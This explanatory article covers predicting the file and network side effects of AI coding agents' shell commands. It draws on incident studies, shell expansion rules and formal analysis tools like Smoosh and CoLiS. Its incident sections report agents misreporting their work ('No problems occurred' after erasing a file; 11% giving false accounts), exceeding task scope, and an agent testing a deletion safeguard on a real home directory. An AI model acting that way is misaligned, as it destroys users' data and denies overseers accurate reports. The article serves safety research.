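# Predicting the side effects of AI agents' shell commands before they run

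## What does it mean to predict a command's side effects?

A shell is a program that reads commands as lines of text and gets the operating system to carry them out. For example, the command `ls` lists the files in a directory, `rm notes.txt` deletes a file, and `make` rebuilds software from its source code. AI agents, which are language models that can act on a computer through a surrounding program, also use shells, often on the machine that holds their user's files. Predicting a command's side effects means working out, before it runs, which files it will create, overwrite, delete or read, and whether it will contact other computers.

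### How an agent's commands reach the machine

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the harness, the program around the language model, puts it into a prompt with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to run `ls` and report the output. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

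Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and the most powerful of them execute code. Codex's shell tool is one of these. A call to it must contain a command and may also give a working directory and a time limit, but it doesn't list the files the command will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a call to a file-editing tool, by contrast, contains the change itself. But editing tools cover only a fixed list of operations, and the agent uses the shell for everything else.

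Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), the shell then reads the text, splits it into words and operators, and parses these into commands. It expands the words by filling in variables, wildcards and nested commands. It redirects input and output where the command specifies it, executes the result, and usually waits to collect the exit status, a number that is 0 if the command succeeded.

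The model receives the command's output, which is the printed text and, typically, the exit status. The side effects are whatever else the command did. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) compares the whole Unix environment to a single running program. Printed text and exit status correspond to a function's return value, and the filesystem corresponds to the heap, the shared memory that a function can alter without returning anything. The output can reveal very little about the side effects. A successful `rm` normally prints nothing and exits with 0, whether it has deleted a scratch file or a year's work. In one of the incident reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

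### The effect set

For measurement, an effect is an operation on an object, such as deleting `tmp.log`, overwriting `config.json` or connecting to a server. Lamprou and colleagues built a Linux tool, try, that captures commands' effects and records each file effect as a path and a type, such as read or write. A command's effect set, E(*c*, *s*), contains all its effects in one situation. It is a function of the command's text, *c*, and the system state, *s*, which is everything the command's behaviour can depend on, including files, variables, the working directory, installed programs, the time and the network.

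A prediction is a second set of the same kind, P, which has to exist before the command runs. It can go wrong in two ways:

- misses = E(*c*, *s*) ∖ P, the real effects that the prediction left out
- false alarms = P ∖ E(*c*, *s*), the predicted effects that do not occur

Two ratios summarise these errors. They come from the study of search engines, where Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, define recall as the fraction of the relevant documents that a search retrieved, and precision as the fraction of the retrieved documents that are relevant. With real effects in place of relevant documents, and predicted effects in place of retrieved ones, the formulas become:

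- precision = |P ∩ E| / |P|
- recall = |P ∩ E| / |E|

The bars denote the number of members in a set. A prediction without misses has a recall of 1, and one without false alarms has a precision of 1. Either score is easy to achieve alone. A predictor can get perfect recall by listing every file on the disk as deleted, or perfect precision by listing only one file that is certain to be deleted.

Suppose an agent issues this command to clean up after a build:

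`rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*`

`rm -rf` deletes the files and directories listed after it without prompting for confirmation. `$OUT` is the current value of the variable OUT, and each asterisk matches any run of characters, so the pattern matches names that contain "tmp". In state *s*₁, the value of OUT is `build`, and the directory `build` holds seven files. Someone who reads the command as "delete the temporary files" predicts that it will delete the five files with temporary-looking names.

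| File in `build` | Predicted deletion | Real deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a.tmp` | yes | yes | correct |
| `b.tmp` | yes | yes | correct |
| `tmp.log` | yes | yes | correct |
| `.tmp_cache` | yes | no | false alarm |
| `.tmp_lock` | yes | no | false alarm |
| `invoice.tmpl` | no | yes | miss |
| `report.pdf` | no | no | correct |

The command leaves the two hidden files in place because, by default, an asterisk at the start of a shell pattern does not match a leading dot. It deletes `invoice.tmpl` because "tmpl" contains "tmp". Three of the five predicted deletions occurred, so precision is 0.6. Three of the four actual deletions were predicted, so recall is 0.75.

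These figures weigh all effects equally, although the one miss is probably the only deletion in the table that anyone would regret. They also depend on what counts as an effect. Running `rm` involves reading its own program file and a system library, and the trace that Lamprou and colleagues print for a simple `grep` search starts with two such reads. If both reads are added to the predicted and real sets, precision rises to 5/7 (about 0.71) and recall to 5/6 (about 0.83), though the user learns nothing new. Counting only file changes, on the other hand, can leave out important effects. Wu and colleagues show a dependency-checking script whose effect set would then be empty, even though it read a file of credentials and tried to open network connections. A reported precision or recall therefore means little unless the reader knows which effects the testers counted.

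State *s*₂ differs from *s*₁ only in that OUT is empty. The shell turns the same command's argument into `/*tmp*` and looks for matches at the root of the filesystem. On an ordinary Linux machine, the only match is `/tmp`, where programs keep temporary data. The command deletes everything there that the user has permission to delete (say six files) and leaves `build` untouched. E(*c*, *s*₁) and E(*c*, *s*₂) have no member in common, so the prediction from the table scores 0 on both measures. An empty variable in this position caused a real accident in 2015, when the updater of Valve's game platform Steam deleted everything its user could write to. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, uses this accident as its main example.

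A command's effects can also depend on the contents of a file. Wu and colleagues compare two project directories in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, to remove old build products and compile again. The Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes, which is only `build/` in one directory but the source code and the repository's history in the other. A method that uses only the command's text has to return the same P for both directories. Since the two effect sets differ, P is wrong for at least one of them.

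### Effects that may happen and effects that must

Usually whoever makes the prediction knows only part of the system state. Let S be the set of all states that fit what is known. Two different predictions then suggest themselves:

- May(*c*, S) = the union of E(*c*, *s*) over all *s* in S, which contains every effect that occurs in at least one possible state
- Must(*c*, S) = the intersection of E(*c*, *s*) over all *s* in S, which contains only the effects that occur in every possible state

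The terms "may" and "must" come from static analysis, which draws conclusions about a program from its text without running it. The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) describes a may analysis as giving what is possibly true, which over-approximates, and a must analysis as giving what is definitely true, which under-approximates. If the actual state is in S, the real effect set E satisfies Must ⊆ E ⊆ May.

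If OUT in the cleanup command is certainly `build`, and the only doubt is whether some program has written `tmp.log` yet, the may set has four deletions and the must set has three, so either is a decent prediction. If OUT could be either `build` or empty, the may set grows to ten deletions, four in `build` and six in `/tmp`, and the must set is empty. Predicting the may set then gives a recall of 1 in either state, but a precision of only 0.4 if OUT is `build` and 0.6 if it is empty. To be sure of missing nothing, the prediction has to include every deletion that happens in some possible state, and those that don't happen in the real state are false alarms. Predicting the must set raises no false alarms, but it also gives no warning of any deletion.

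For real programs, nobody can compute the may set exactly in general. Møller and Schwartzbach cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which states, informally, that all interesting questions about the input and output of programs in ordinary programming languages are undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly for every program. An analysis that must not miss any effect therefore has to overestimate the set, returning "maybe" wherever it cannot determine the answer. Returning "maybe" every time would miss nothing but would be useless, so the engineering goal is to give a more definite answer as often as possible.

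Lazarek and colleagues observe that `rm a b c` may fail to delete any subset of its three arguments, so it has eight possible outcomes, and a script with a few such lines has thousands. Almost any script would also do something dangerous in a sufficiently unusual environment. A tool that warned of every such possibility would flag nearly every part of every program, and its users would presumably stop reading the warnings.

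Practical tools give up part of the guarantee instead. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its authors know of does this on purpose. Such a tool typically covers all the possible behaviours of most language features and treats a few troublesome features as if they did nothing. An analysis that keeps the guarantee is usually called "sound", but the word is used in more than one way. Møller and Schwartzbach explain that people call a verification tool sound if it never misses an error, and an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine. Because these are opposite guarantees, it is safer to ask directly about misses and false alarms.

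### Predicting an effect and judging it

There are five main ways to produce P. Text rules compare the command with patterns for known dangers, such as a recursive deletion of a home directory. Symbolic execution follows the paths through a script with unknowns in place of concrete values, and uses a solver to find which outcomes are possible. A program's dry-run option, often `--dry-run` or `-n`, makes it report what it would do without doing it. A trial run executes the command for real but keeps its file changes separate from the live files, so that somebody can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. The fifth way is to ask a language model what the command will do. These methods differ largely in how much of *s* they use, from little or nothing for simple text rules to nearly everything for a trial run.

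Even a perfect prediction of a command's effects does not establish whether the user wants them. For example, Wu and colleagues note that deleting the same files can be necessary for one task and seriously harmful in another. The approver, meaning the person, rule set or model that decides whether a proposed command may run, still has to compare the effects with the user's request. Zhong and colleagues made the same distinction when they collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, because a requested action is not misuse, even though its effect may be the same.

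An agent can misjudge a command's effects even when it can see them. Zhong and colleagues also gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, on a filesystem that showed the agent what each command had changed. In 8 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, it took the changes to be part of its goal and left them in place.

Because an approver gives one verdict on a whole command, testers of approvers count errors by the command. A "false alarm" is then a harmless command that the approver flagged as harmful. The two ways of counting can give different results. The prediction in the table contains two false alarms, about a cache and a lock file that few people would miss, so an approver relying on it would probably let the command run. The approver would then also let through the deletion of `invoice.tmpl`, the only deletion the prediction left out.

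## How often do agents' commands do harm that nobody foresaw?

Nobody appears to have published the share of agents' commands that do unforeseen harm. The best evidence available is a set of 290 public reports of cases that went wrong, which Zhong and colleagues gathered and which date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are issues on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code and bug reports. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports concern 13 harnesses, chiefly Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

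### What the reports contain

Zhong and colleagues sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents, in which somebody suffered confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws without a demonstrated impact. The weaknesses presumably include the many complaints that a harness kept asking for permission after the user had told it to stop.

The researchers read 100 of the 290 reports and defined categories for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output on the rest, and refined the definitions as they went. They do not report how often the agent's labels matched theirs.

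The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Many reports leave out some facts, such as whether the user got the files back. Each row of the table is based only on the reports that include the relevant fact, so the denominators differ between rows.

| Fact recorded | Share of the reports that give this fact |
|---|---|
| Operation | writing 44%, deletion 39%, leak of secrets 17% |
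| Place of the harm | outside the project directory 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent's reaction | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| User's awareness | noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, stayed unaware 8% |
| Recovery | easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

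Agents do more of the damage by overwriting files than by deleting them. They replaced source files with placeholder stubs, cut files down to zero bytes, or replaced real data with generated data. A predictor that lists only deletions would miss all of these cases.

In the last row, 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in partial or total unrecoverable loss. That share may be too high, because people who lost everything may be more inclined to write about it than people who restored their file with `git checkout`. Selection affects the awareness row even more. Users who never notice the damage can't report it, and the cases in which the user stayed unaware come from security researchers, who typically describe silent theft of credentials. The 83% may therefore be far too high for harm in general.

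These percentages also cover tools other than the shell. Several reports attribute the problem to a harness's built-in editing tool. In one, the tool emptied a file when it couldn't find the text it was meant to replace. Zhong and colleagues do not give separate impact figures for the shell.

### Causes that bear on prediction

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports and could assign several to each. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of requests to 105.

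Many of these failures have little to do with predicting effects. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Such an agent may know exactly which files it will delete. In 50 reports the model went beyond the scope of the task.

Incorrect tool use, with 27 reports (about 9%), is closer to the subject. In these cases, the model understood the task but issued a command that did something else. In one case, faulty quotation marks in a Windows deletion command wiped more than 350 GB from a drive, although the user had switched on Cursor's protections against deleting files and touching external ones. In another, the agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands an unquoted `~` to the path of the user's home directory, which holds the user's own files and settings, so the command deleted that directory instead.

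Other reports describe commands that would have been harmless if the system had been in the state the agent assumed. One agent meant to run `rm -rf *` in a build subdirectory, but its shell had lost track of the working directory after the user interrupted it, and the command ran at the top of the project. Another agent copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The originals on the disk were zero-byte placeholders for files kept in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty, and the user lost 110 documents. Directories can also contain pointers to other places. In September 2026, an agent deleted 48,000 files through one such pointer, a Windows junction (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*).

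Yet some very destructive commands are easy to read. Willison (2025) reproduced the command behind one of the reports in the collection, in which an agent cleaning up an old repository deleted most of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three arguments are project directories and the fourth is the home directory. Anyone who knows what `~/` means could have predicted the loss without looking at the machine.

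Most harnesses filter commands with text rules before running them. Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports (18%) in which such a filter failed because it checked the command's text rather than its effect. A rule against `rm` doesn't block the many other commands that can delete the same file. A command's effect also depends on its arguments, and attackers have used approved commands to write files and run their own code. Filters also raise false alarms. One permission checker mistook backticks inside quoted text, where they are ordinary characters, for a nested command.

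A sandbox restricts the files that a command can reach, which avoids the problem of reading the text. But in 41 reports (14%) the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes were too tight and blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turned the protection off. Others were too loose, since an agent can still delete any project file it can write to or leak any credential it can read. A sandbox limits the effects a command may have, but an approver still can't tell from it which of them will occur.

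That leaves the user to review the action, but users often see only the command. In 31 reports, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. One version of Codex displayed only the part of a command before the first `&&`, which chains commands together. Long commands are also hard to review. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex simple file operations, it wrapped even a one-word replacement in a script with error handling, and its longest command ran to 330 characters. In 80 reports, nobody reviewed the action because the user had switched on automatic approval. The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them.

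### Why the reports give no rate

The 158 incidents can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many commands the agents ran over the same two years. Zhong and colleagues put the users of coding agents in the millions, so the total must be very large. The number of harmful commands that nobody reported is also unknown. Unforeseen harm could be extremely rare per command and still regularly ruin users' home directories.

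Comparisons between products have the same problem. Claude Code has three times as many reports as Gemini, but that could reflect more users, longer sessions or a more active issue tracker. The collection also stops in March 2026, so it contains nothing about models released since.

Agent developers may be better able to calculate a rate because they can see more of how their agents are used. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described an investigation into "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to his statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when Codex had full access to the machine and no sandbox. The model tried to change HOME, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The statement confirms that the failure occurs but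 doesn't include the number of sessions or commands needed to calculate a rate.

### A deleted profile directory

Two widely reported losses followed in August 2026. In the first, a Reddit user asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to create a backup on a Windows computer. The agent put the backup in the wrong directory, then tried to remove it by running `rm -rf` on `/c/Users/<account name>`, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

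The agent apparently mistook this path for the misplaced backup. It was working in a Unix-style shell, where `/c/Users/name` is the same directory as `C:\Users\name`, the user's profile (the Windows counterpart of a home directory). Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users' folders!*, lists a profile's usual contents, including documents, pictures, browser data, source code and the keys used to log in to other machines. The user wrote that the whole drive was gone, but Rocky points out that the command visible in the screenshots targets only the profile, so Windows and the installed programs would have survived.

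The command's text and the fact that the two paths were the same were enough to predict the loss, because the command contained no wildcard or variable to resolve. Listing the directory would have shown the user's own folders where the agent expected a fresh backup. Comparing the path with HOME should also have worked, because in Git Bash, a common shell of this type, HOME normally holds exactly that path.

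All the evidence comes from the user's post and its screenshots. The screenshots support the wording of the command, but we have only the user's word for the original request, the misplaced backup and the extent of the loss. The journalists blamed confusion over path notation, which does not fit very well with the agent's reported reply, "Sorry, typo." A typo would mean that the agent meant to delete a different path and wrote this one by accident. The same check would have caught either mistake.

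### A deleted 700 GB home directory

Later that month, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost the home directory of his programming machine. His thread *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), dated 26 August, traces the loss to an attempt to save disk space. His agents kept leaving gigabytes of data in `/tmp`, so he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to give each agent a part of `/tmp` that would be deleted afterwards. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running, so that their files would not be deleted while they worked. Guillemot told it that the script felt over-complicated.

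Fable then started an unrequested adversarial review of its own design. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and each time the session switched to a less capable model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 identified that a symbolic link in `/tmp`, an entry that points to another path, could cause a deletion to remove data stored elsewhere. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to refuse any target outside `/tmp` and, to prove that the script worked, ran it with the home directory as the target.

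Accounts of the next step differ. Guillemot writes only that the protection did not work. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the cause as a "fatal variable collision". According to 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика*, a Russian-language retelling of that article, the model correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target but then used the same variable for the test and for the clean-up afterwards. Such a script would set a variable TARGET to the home directory, check that the safeguard refuses it, and then run `rm -rf "$TARGET"` to remove the test's leftovers.

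In Guillemot's account, the agent expected the script to refuse to delete anything. In the other account, it presumably expected the command to delete a few scratch files. In both, the command deleted the home directory, about 700 GB according to Tom's Hardware. The unwanted files in `/tmp`, the only ones the script was supposed to be able to delete, survived.

If the variable was at fault, printing its value just before the clean-up would have exposed the mistake. If the safeguard was at fault, the agent could have found out by running the script on an empty directory created for the test outside `/tmp`. Any path outside `/tmp` would have tested the rule equally well, and losing almost any other would have done less harm.

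This case, too, rests on the user's account. Guillemot attached a screenshot of terminal output to his first post, and Campbell (2026), who shared a copy, describes it as an explanation of the mistake. An explanation printed after the event is weaker evidence than the script or a trace of what it did. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, but one failure on one machine cannot show that Fable would have avoided it. Guillemot recovered part of his data. Many files were on GitHub, and Codex reconstructed others from fragments in places such as git repositories, session logs and `/tmp`, which had not been deleted.

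## Why is a shell command's meaning hard to read from its text?

Several agents in the incident reports lost files because the command that ran differed slightly from the one they had written. A shell rewrites each command several times before it starts a program, and the program receives only the final version. The rewriting rules are fixed, but most of them use information from the system's current state, so the same line can become different commands at different times.

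### From a line of text to separate words

The shell first splits the line into words and operators, such as `>` and `&&`, and spacing can change the result. `echo 2 >a` writes the character 2 into the file `a`, whereas `echo 2>a` leaves `a` empty. In the second command, the 2 is directly before `>`, so the shell treats it as the number of an output channel. Channel 2 carries error messages, and this command produces none.

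Before running a command, the shell replaces aliases, which are abbreviations the user has defined. Many people make `rm` an alias for `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion. But a separately started shell does not inherit aliases, according to The Open Group. The command `rm notes.txt` may therefore ask for confirmation in the user's own terminal but delete the file at once when an agent runs it in a separate shell.

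The shell runs each complete command before it parses the next one, so if the last line of a script contains a syntax error, the shell will normally have run everything above it before it reports the error.

### The seven expansions

The shell next performs the seven kinds of expansion listed in the POSIX standard. It does tilde expansion, parameter expansion, command substitution and arithmetic expansion together, from left to right. It then does field splitting, pathname expansion and quote removal, in that order.

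Tilde expansion replaces `~` with the value of HOME, and `~root` with the home directory of the user root. The shell expands a username after `~` only if the name is written out in the text. In an example from Greenberg and Blatt's *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (2020), the variable `usr` has the value `root`, and `echo ~root` prints `/var/root`, but `echo ~$usr` prints `~root`.

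Parameter expansion fills in variables, optionally with a default value. `${OUT:-build}` gives `build` if OUT is unset or empty, while `${OUT-build}` gives `build` only if OUT is unset. If OUT is set but empty, `rm -rf "${OUT:-build}"/*` clears the `build` directory, and the same command without the colon starts deleting at the root of the filesystem.

Command substitution runs the command inside `$(...)` and inserts its output. `echo "$(rm a.txt)"` deletes the file because a dollar sign keeps its special meaning inside double quotes, whereas `echo '$(rm a.txt)'` prints the text between the quotation marks. Letting the shell expand a command in order to check it is therefore risky, since the expansion itself can do the damage. Whether the nested command runs can also depend on the shell's state. For example, `${x:-$(ls)}` runs `ls` only if `x` is unset or empty.

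Arithmetic expansion can change variables too. If `n` is 3, both `rm log.$((n+1))` and `rm log.$((n+=1))` delete `log.4`. The version with `+=` also sets `n` to 4, so running it again deletes `log.5`.

Field splitting then splits the results of unquoted expansions at separators, by default spaces, tabs and newlines. If `f` holds `a b`, then `rm "$f"` deletes one file called `a b`, but `rm $f` deletes two files, `a` and `b`. A bug of this kind in Apple's iTunes updater wiped users' drives in 2001. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, a 2025 workshop talk by Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, illustrates it with the command `rm -fr $ITUNESROOT`. When the variable holds a path that begins `/mnt/drive 2/`, the shell splits it at the space, and `rm` deletes `/mnt/drive`.

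Splitting can also leave no word. If DIR is empty, `cd $DIR` becomes `cd` with no argument, which changes to the home directory. If the next command is `rm -rf *`, it deletes the user's files there.

Pathname expansion replaces a word that contains wildcards with the names of the matching files, or leaves the word alone if nothing matches. Consider `find . -name *.log -delete`, which looks like an instruction to delete every log file in the current directory and below it. What it does depends on how many log files the current directory itself contains:

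- With none, `find` receives the pattern `*.log` and deletes all log files in the subdirectories.
- With one, say `old.log`, `find` receives that name and deletes only files called `old.log`.
- With two or more, `find` stops with an error and deletes nothing.

The shell removes quotation marks last, and only those from the original text. `rm "my file"` deletes the file `my file`. But if the variable `f` contains the same nine characters, including the quotation marks, `rm $f` tries to delete two files named `"my` and `file"`.

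Individual shells add their own expansions. Bash, the usual interactive shell on Linux, performs brace expansion first, according to the *Shell Expansions* section of GNU's Bash manual. In Bash, `rm {a,b}.txt` deletes `a.txt` and `b.txt`. Dash, the default `sh` on Debian and Ubuntu, has no brace expansion, so the same command tries to delete a single file named `{a,b}.txt`.

### Handing over to a program

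After expanding the words, the shell carries out the redirections. For `>`, it creates the target file or empties an existing one before the program starts. `sort names.txt > names.txt` therefore gives `sort` an empty file to read, and the original contents are lost, whereas `sort -o names.txt names.txt` sorts the file in place.

The shell then works out what the command's first word refers to. It may be a function, a command built into the shell, or a program file in one of the directories listed in the variable PATH. If a project puts its own directory at the front of PATH, `make` may run a script of that name instead of the usual program.

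Finally, the shell asks the operating system to start the program and passes it the remaining words as plain strings, without interpreting them. In `rm -r old`, `-r` is an option only because `rm` treats it as one. `rm *` normally leaves subdirectories in place, but if the directory contains a file named `-r`, the wildcard inserts that name into the command, and GNU `rm` treats it as an option and deletes the subdirectories as well.

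By default, a script doesn't stop if a program it runs fails. The Open Group's table of errors requires the shell to exit after a syntax error in a script but to continue after an ordinary command fails.

### The Steam updater bug

All of this came together in the updater that deleted Steam users' files in 2015. Two lines of the script matter:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

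The `STEAMROOT=` line is supposed to find the script's directory. `$0` holds the path used to start the script, and `%/*` removes its last slash and everything after it. The script changes to the resulting directory and, if that succeeds, prints the directory's full path, `PWD`. Command substitution captures the printed path, and the line stores it in `STEAMROOT`. The `rm` line then clears the directory for a new installation.

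Lazarek and colleagues explain what happens if someone starts the script from its own directory, without giving a path:

| Step | Started as `/opt/steam/update.sh` | Started as `update.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `${0%/*}` | `/opt/steam` | `update.sh` |
| `cd` | succeeds | fails |
| `echo $PWD` | prints `/opt/steam` | does not run |
| STEAMROOT | `/opt/steam` | empty |
| `"$STEAMROOT/"*` | everything in `/opt/steam` | everything in `/` |

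The name `update.sh` contains no slash, so `%/*` removes nothing. `cd` then fails because `update.sh` is a file, not a directory. Its error message goes to standard error, which command substitution does not capture, so STEAMROOT is set to an empty string. The script continues for another 342 lines, with 83 branching points, before it reaches the deletion.

Careful quoting would not have prevented this, because both lines already have quotation marks in the right places. The asterisk has to stand outside them to work as a wildcard. By default, GNU's `rm` does not delete the root directory, `/`, but here the shell had already replaced `/*` with a list of ordinary directories such as `/home` and `/media`, so `rm` never received `/` itself.

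The bug became known when a GitHub user called keyvin reported it on 14 January 2015. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the report. According to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*, keyvin had moved his Steam folder and could no longer start the program. After a crash and a restart, Steam reinstalled itself, and he found that his files were gone. He also lost the contents of his 3 TB external backup drive, because it was mounted under `/media`. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* notes that file permissions protected the operating system, and keyvin had most of his important files in the cloud.

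He wrote that he was not sure what had happened. Moving the folder could have triggered the bug even if nobody started the script by its bare name, because `cd` also fails on a path that no longer exists.

The obvious fix is to check STEAMROOT before deleting anything. In the paper accompanying their talk, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) show two versions of such a check that differ by one character. With `!=`, the script deletes files only if STEAMROOT does not lead to the root directory, whereas with `=`, it deletes files only if STEAMROOT does lead there.

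### Smoosh, a formal definition of the shell

A person can work through one script this way, but a program needs exact rules. The POSIX standard describes the shell language in 98 pages of English prose. Greenberg and Blatt turned this description into Smoosh, a formal semantics that defines mathematically what each construct does. Each rule takes a shell state and a partly processed command, and gives the next state and what remains of the command. The state includes variables, functions, aliases, the working directory and the last exit status. The rules for expansion and execution refer to each other, because commands contain words, and a word can itself contain a command.

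The definition is also a program, so people can run Smoosh and test it like any other shell. Smoosh failed none of the 418 tests in the official POSIX suite that do not depend on language settings, while Bash failed 4, dash 20 and another shell, mksh, 35. Smoosh failed one of 312 tests in a separate suite, Modernish, because it borrows dash's parser, which mishandles some characters. These scores are a little flattering because Greenberg and Blatt used the suites during development, and they say they deliberately made Smoosh fit outdated tests in at least two places.

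For prediction, the results for the other shells are at least as interesting. Greenberg and Blatt wrote 161 further tests of obscure behaviour, and each of the six established shells in their comparison failed between 30 and 52 of them. Some of these failures are only differences in the wording of an error message. Others change which commands run. Take this line:

`f() { break; echo hi; }; while true; do f; break; done`

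Most shells print "hi". In zsh and in the old version of Bash that comes with macOS, the `break` inside the function ends the loop outside it, so `echo hi` never runs. If `echo hi` were a deletion command instead, only some shells would delete the file. The standard permits both results. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 places where it leaves the shell's behaviour "unspecified" and 17 where it leaves it "undefined". Smoosh generally picks one behaviour in such cases, which may differ from that of the shell on the user's machine.

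Smoosh leaves out language settings, which affect things such as which characters the wildcard range `[a-z]` matches. It can also run in a simulated operating system, where commands can do no harm, and Greenberg and Blatt use this mode to display expansions step by step. But the simulation contains only the names of files and directories, not their contents, and it follows a single path when a branch depends on an unknown value. It also can't run external programs, so it can show the arguments `rm` would receive but not the effects of running it.

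### Debian's installation scripts

The CoLiS project went further towards predicting effects, but for a narrower set of scripts, the maintainer scripts included in some packages for the Linux distribution Debian. These scripts run with full administrator rights when somebody installs, upgrades or removes the package. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) counts 28,814 of them, 99% in POSIX shell.

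The project designed a smaller language, also called CoLiS, instead of formalising the whole shell. CoLiS has a formal semantics and fewer ambiguities than the shell. For example, it makes explicit where a string splits into several arguments. A translator converts shell scripts into CoLiS, and the researchers then use symbolic execution to work out how a script can change the filesystem.

Analysing the installation scripts also required command specifications, formal statements of what a command requires and what it changes. These specifications cover most of the Unix commands that the scripts call, and describe each one as relations between the directory tree before and after the command. In one package, `rancid-cgi`, the analysis showed that the installation script fails if `/etc/rancid/apache.conf` is a directory, because `rm` without `-r` can't delete directories.

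The researchers used automated provers to check that their interpreter follows the semantics of CoLiS. They could not prove that the translation from shell is correct, so they reviewed it by hand and compared its results with dash's on a set of test scripts. The comparison exposed errors in the translator and a point where dash departs from POSIX. On real packages, the tools found over 150 violations of Debian's rules that led to bug reports. Maintainers had fixed more than half of these by 2020, and more than two-thirds by the time of a later paper, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian*.

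This is good evidence that formal analysis finds real bugs, but maintainer scripts are unusually easy to analyse. Becker and colleagues found that most variables in these scripts work like constants and that none of the functions are recursive. Even so, the translator rejected 23% of the scripts, in some cases because they used wildcards. It would presumably reject the cleanup command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*` for the same reason. When Greenberg and Blatt tested the CoLiS interpreter of the time, it passed only 8 of their 161 tests, mostly because it lacked the required features. The CoLiS analysis also assumes that no other process interferes, and it does not follow symbolic links in the middle of a path.

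### The argument over analysis in advance

Two papers at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems, examined whether such methods could ever work for shell programs in general. Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021) were pessimistic in *Unix Shell Programming*. They pointed out that a shell program can call any program in any language, that it depends on state that changes as it runs, and that few people understand the shell's rules. An analysis done in advance must either assume that the state will stay the same, and miss some effects, or assume the worst about everything that could change, and raise so many false alarms that it is useless.

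Greenberg and colleagues' alternative, Jash, waits until just before each command runs, when the values of its variables are available. They designed it to make scripts faster, and their reported experiment timed the sorting of a 3 GB file, so it provides no evidence about predicting damage. Waiting until then would help a predictor too, because it could check whether STEAMROOT is empty. But the system would still have to avoid expansions with side effects, and Greenberg and colleagues rely on Smoosh's semantics to identify those.

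Four years later, all three argued the opposite in a paper with Lazarek, Jung and colleagues. They proposed using symbolic execution to deal with changes to files and a separate analysis to describe the text that programs pass to each other. If neither gave a definite answer, a monitor would watch the script and stop it before it did something dangerous.

The paper also suggests a way to avoid writing each command's specification by hand. A language model reads a command's manual and extracts its options. The system then runs the command with many combinations of options, on files, on directories and on nonexistent paths, and records what changes. For `rm -f -r` with one path, the resulting specification is that if the path exists beforehand, it will not exist afterwards and the exit status will be 0. That is wrong for a file the user has no permission to delete, so the quality of a specification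 depends on which situations the test runs include.

Lazarek, Jung and colleagues support their case with worked examples, mainly variants of the Steam script, rather than measurements on a large collection of programs. Some of these researchers later built SaSh, a tool that finds the Steam bug by following both outcomes of the `cd`. The pessimists' description of the difficulties still seems right, but the CoLiS results had already shown that an analysis can leave out much of the shell and still be useful.

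### What the shell's rules leave out

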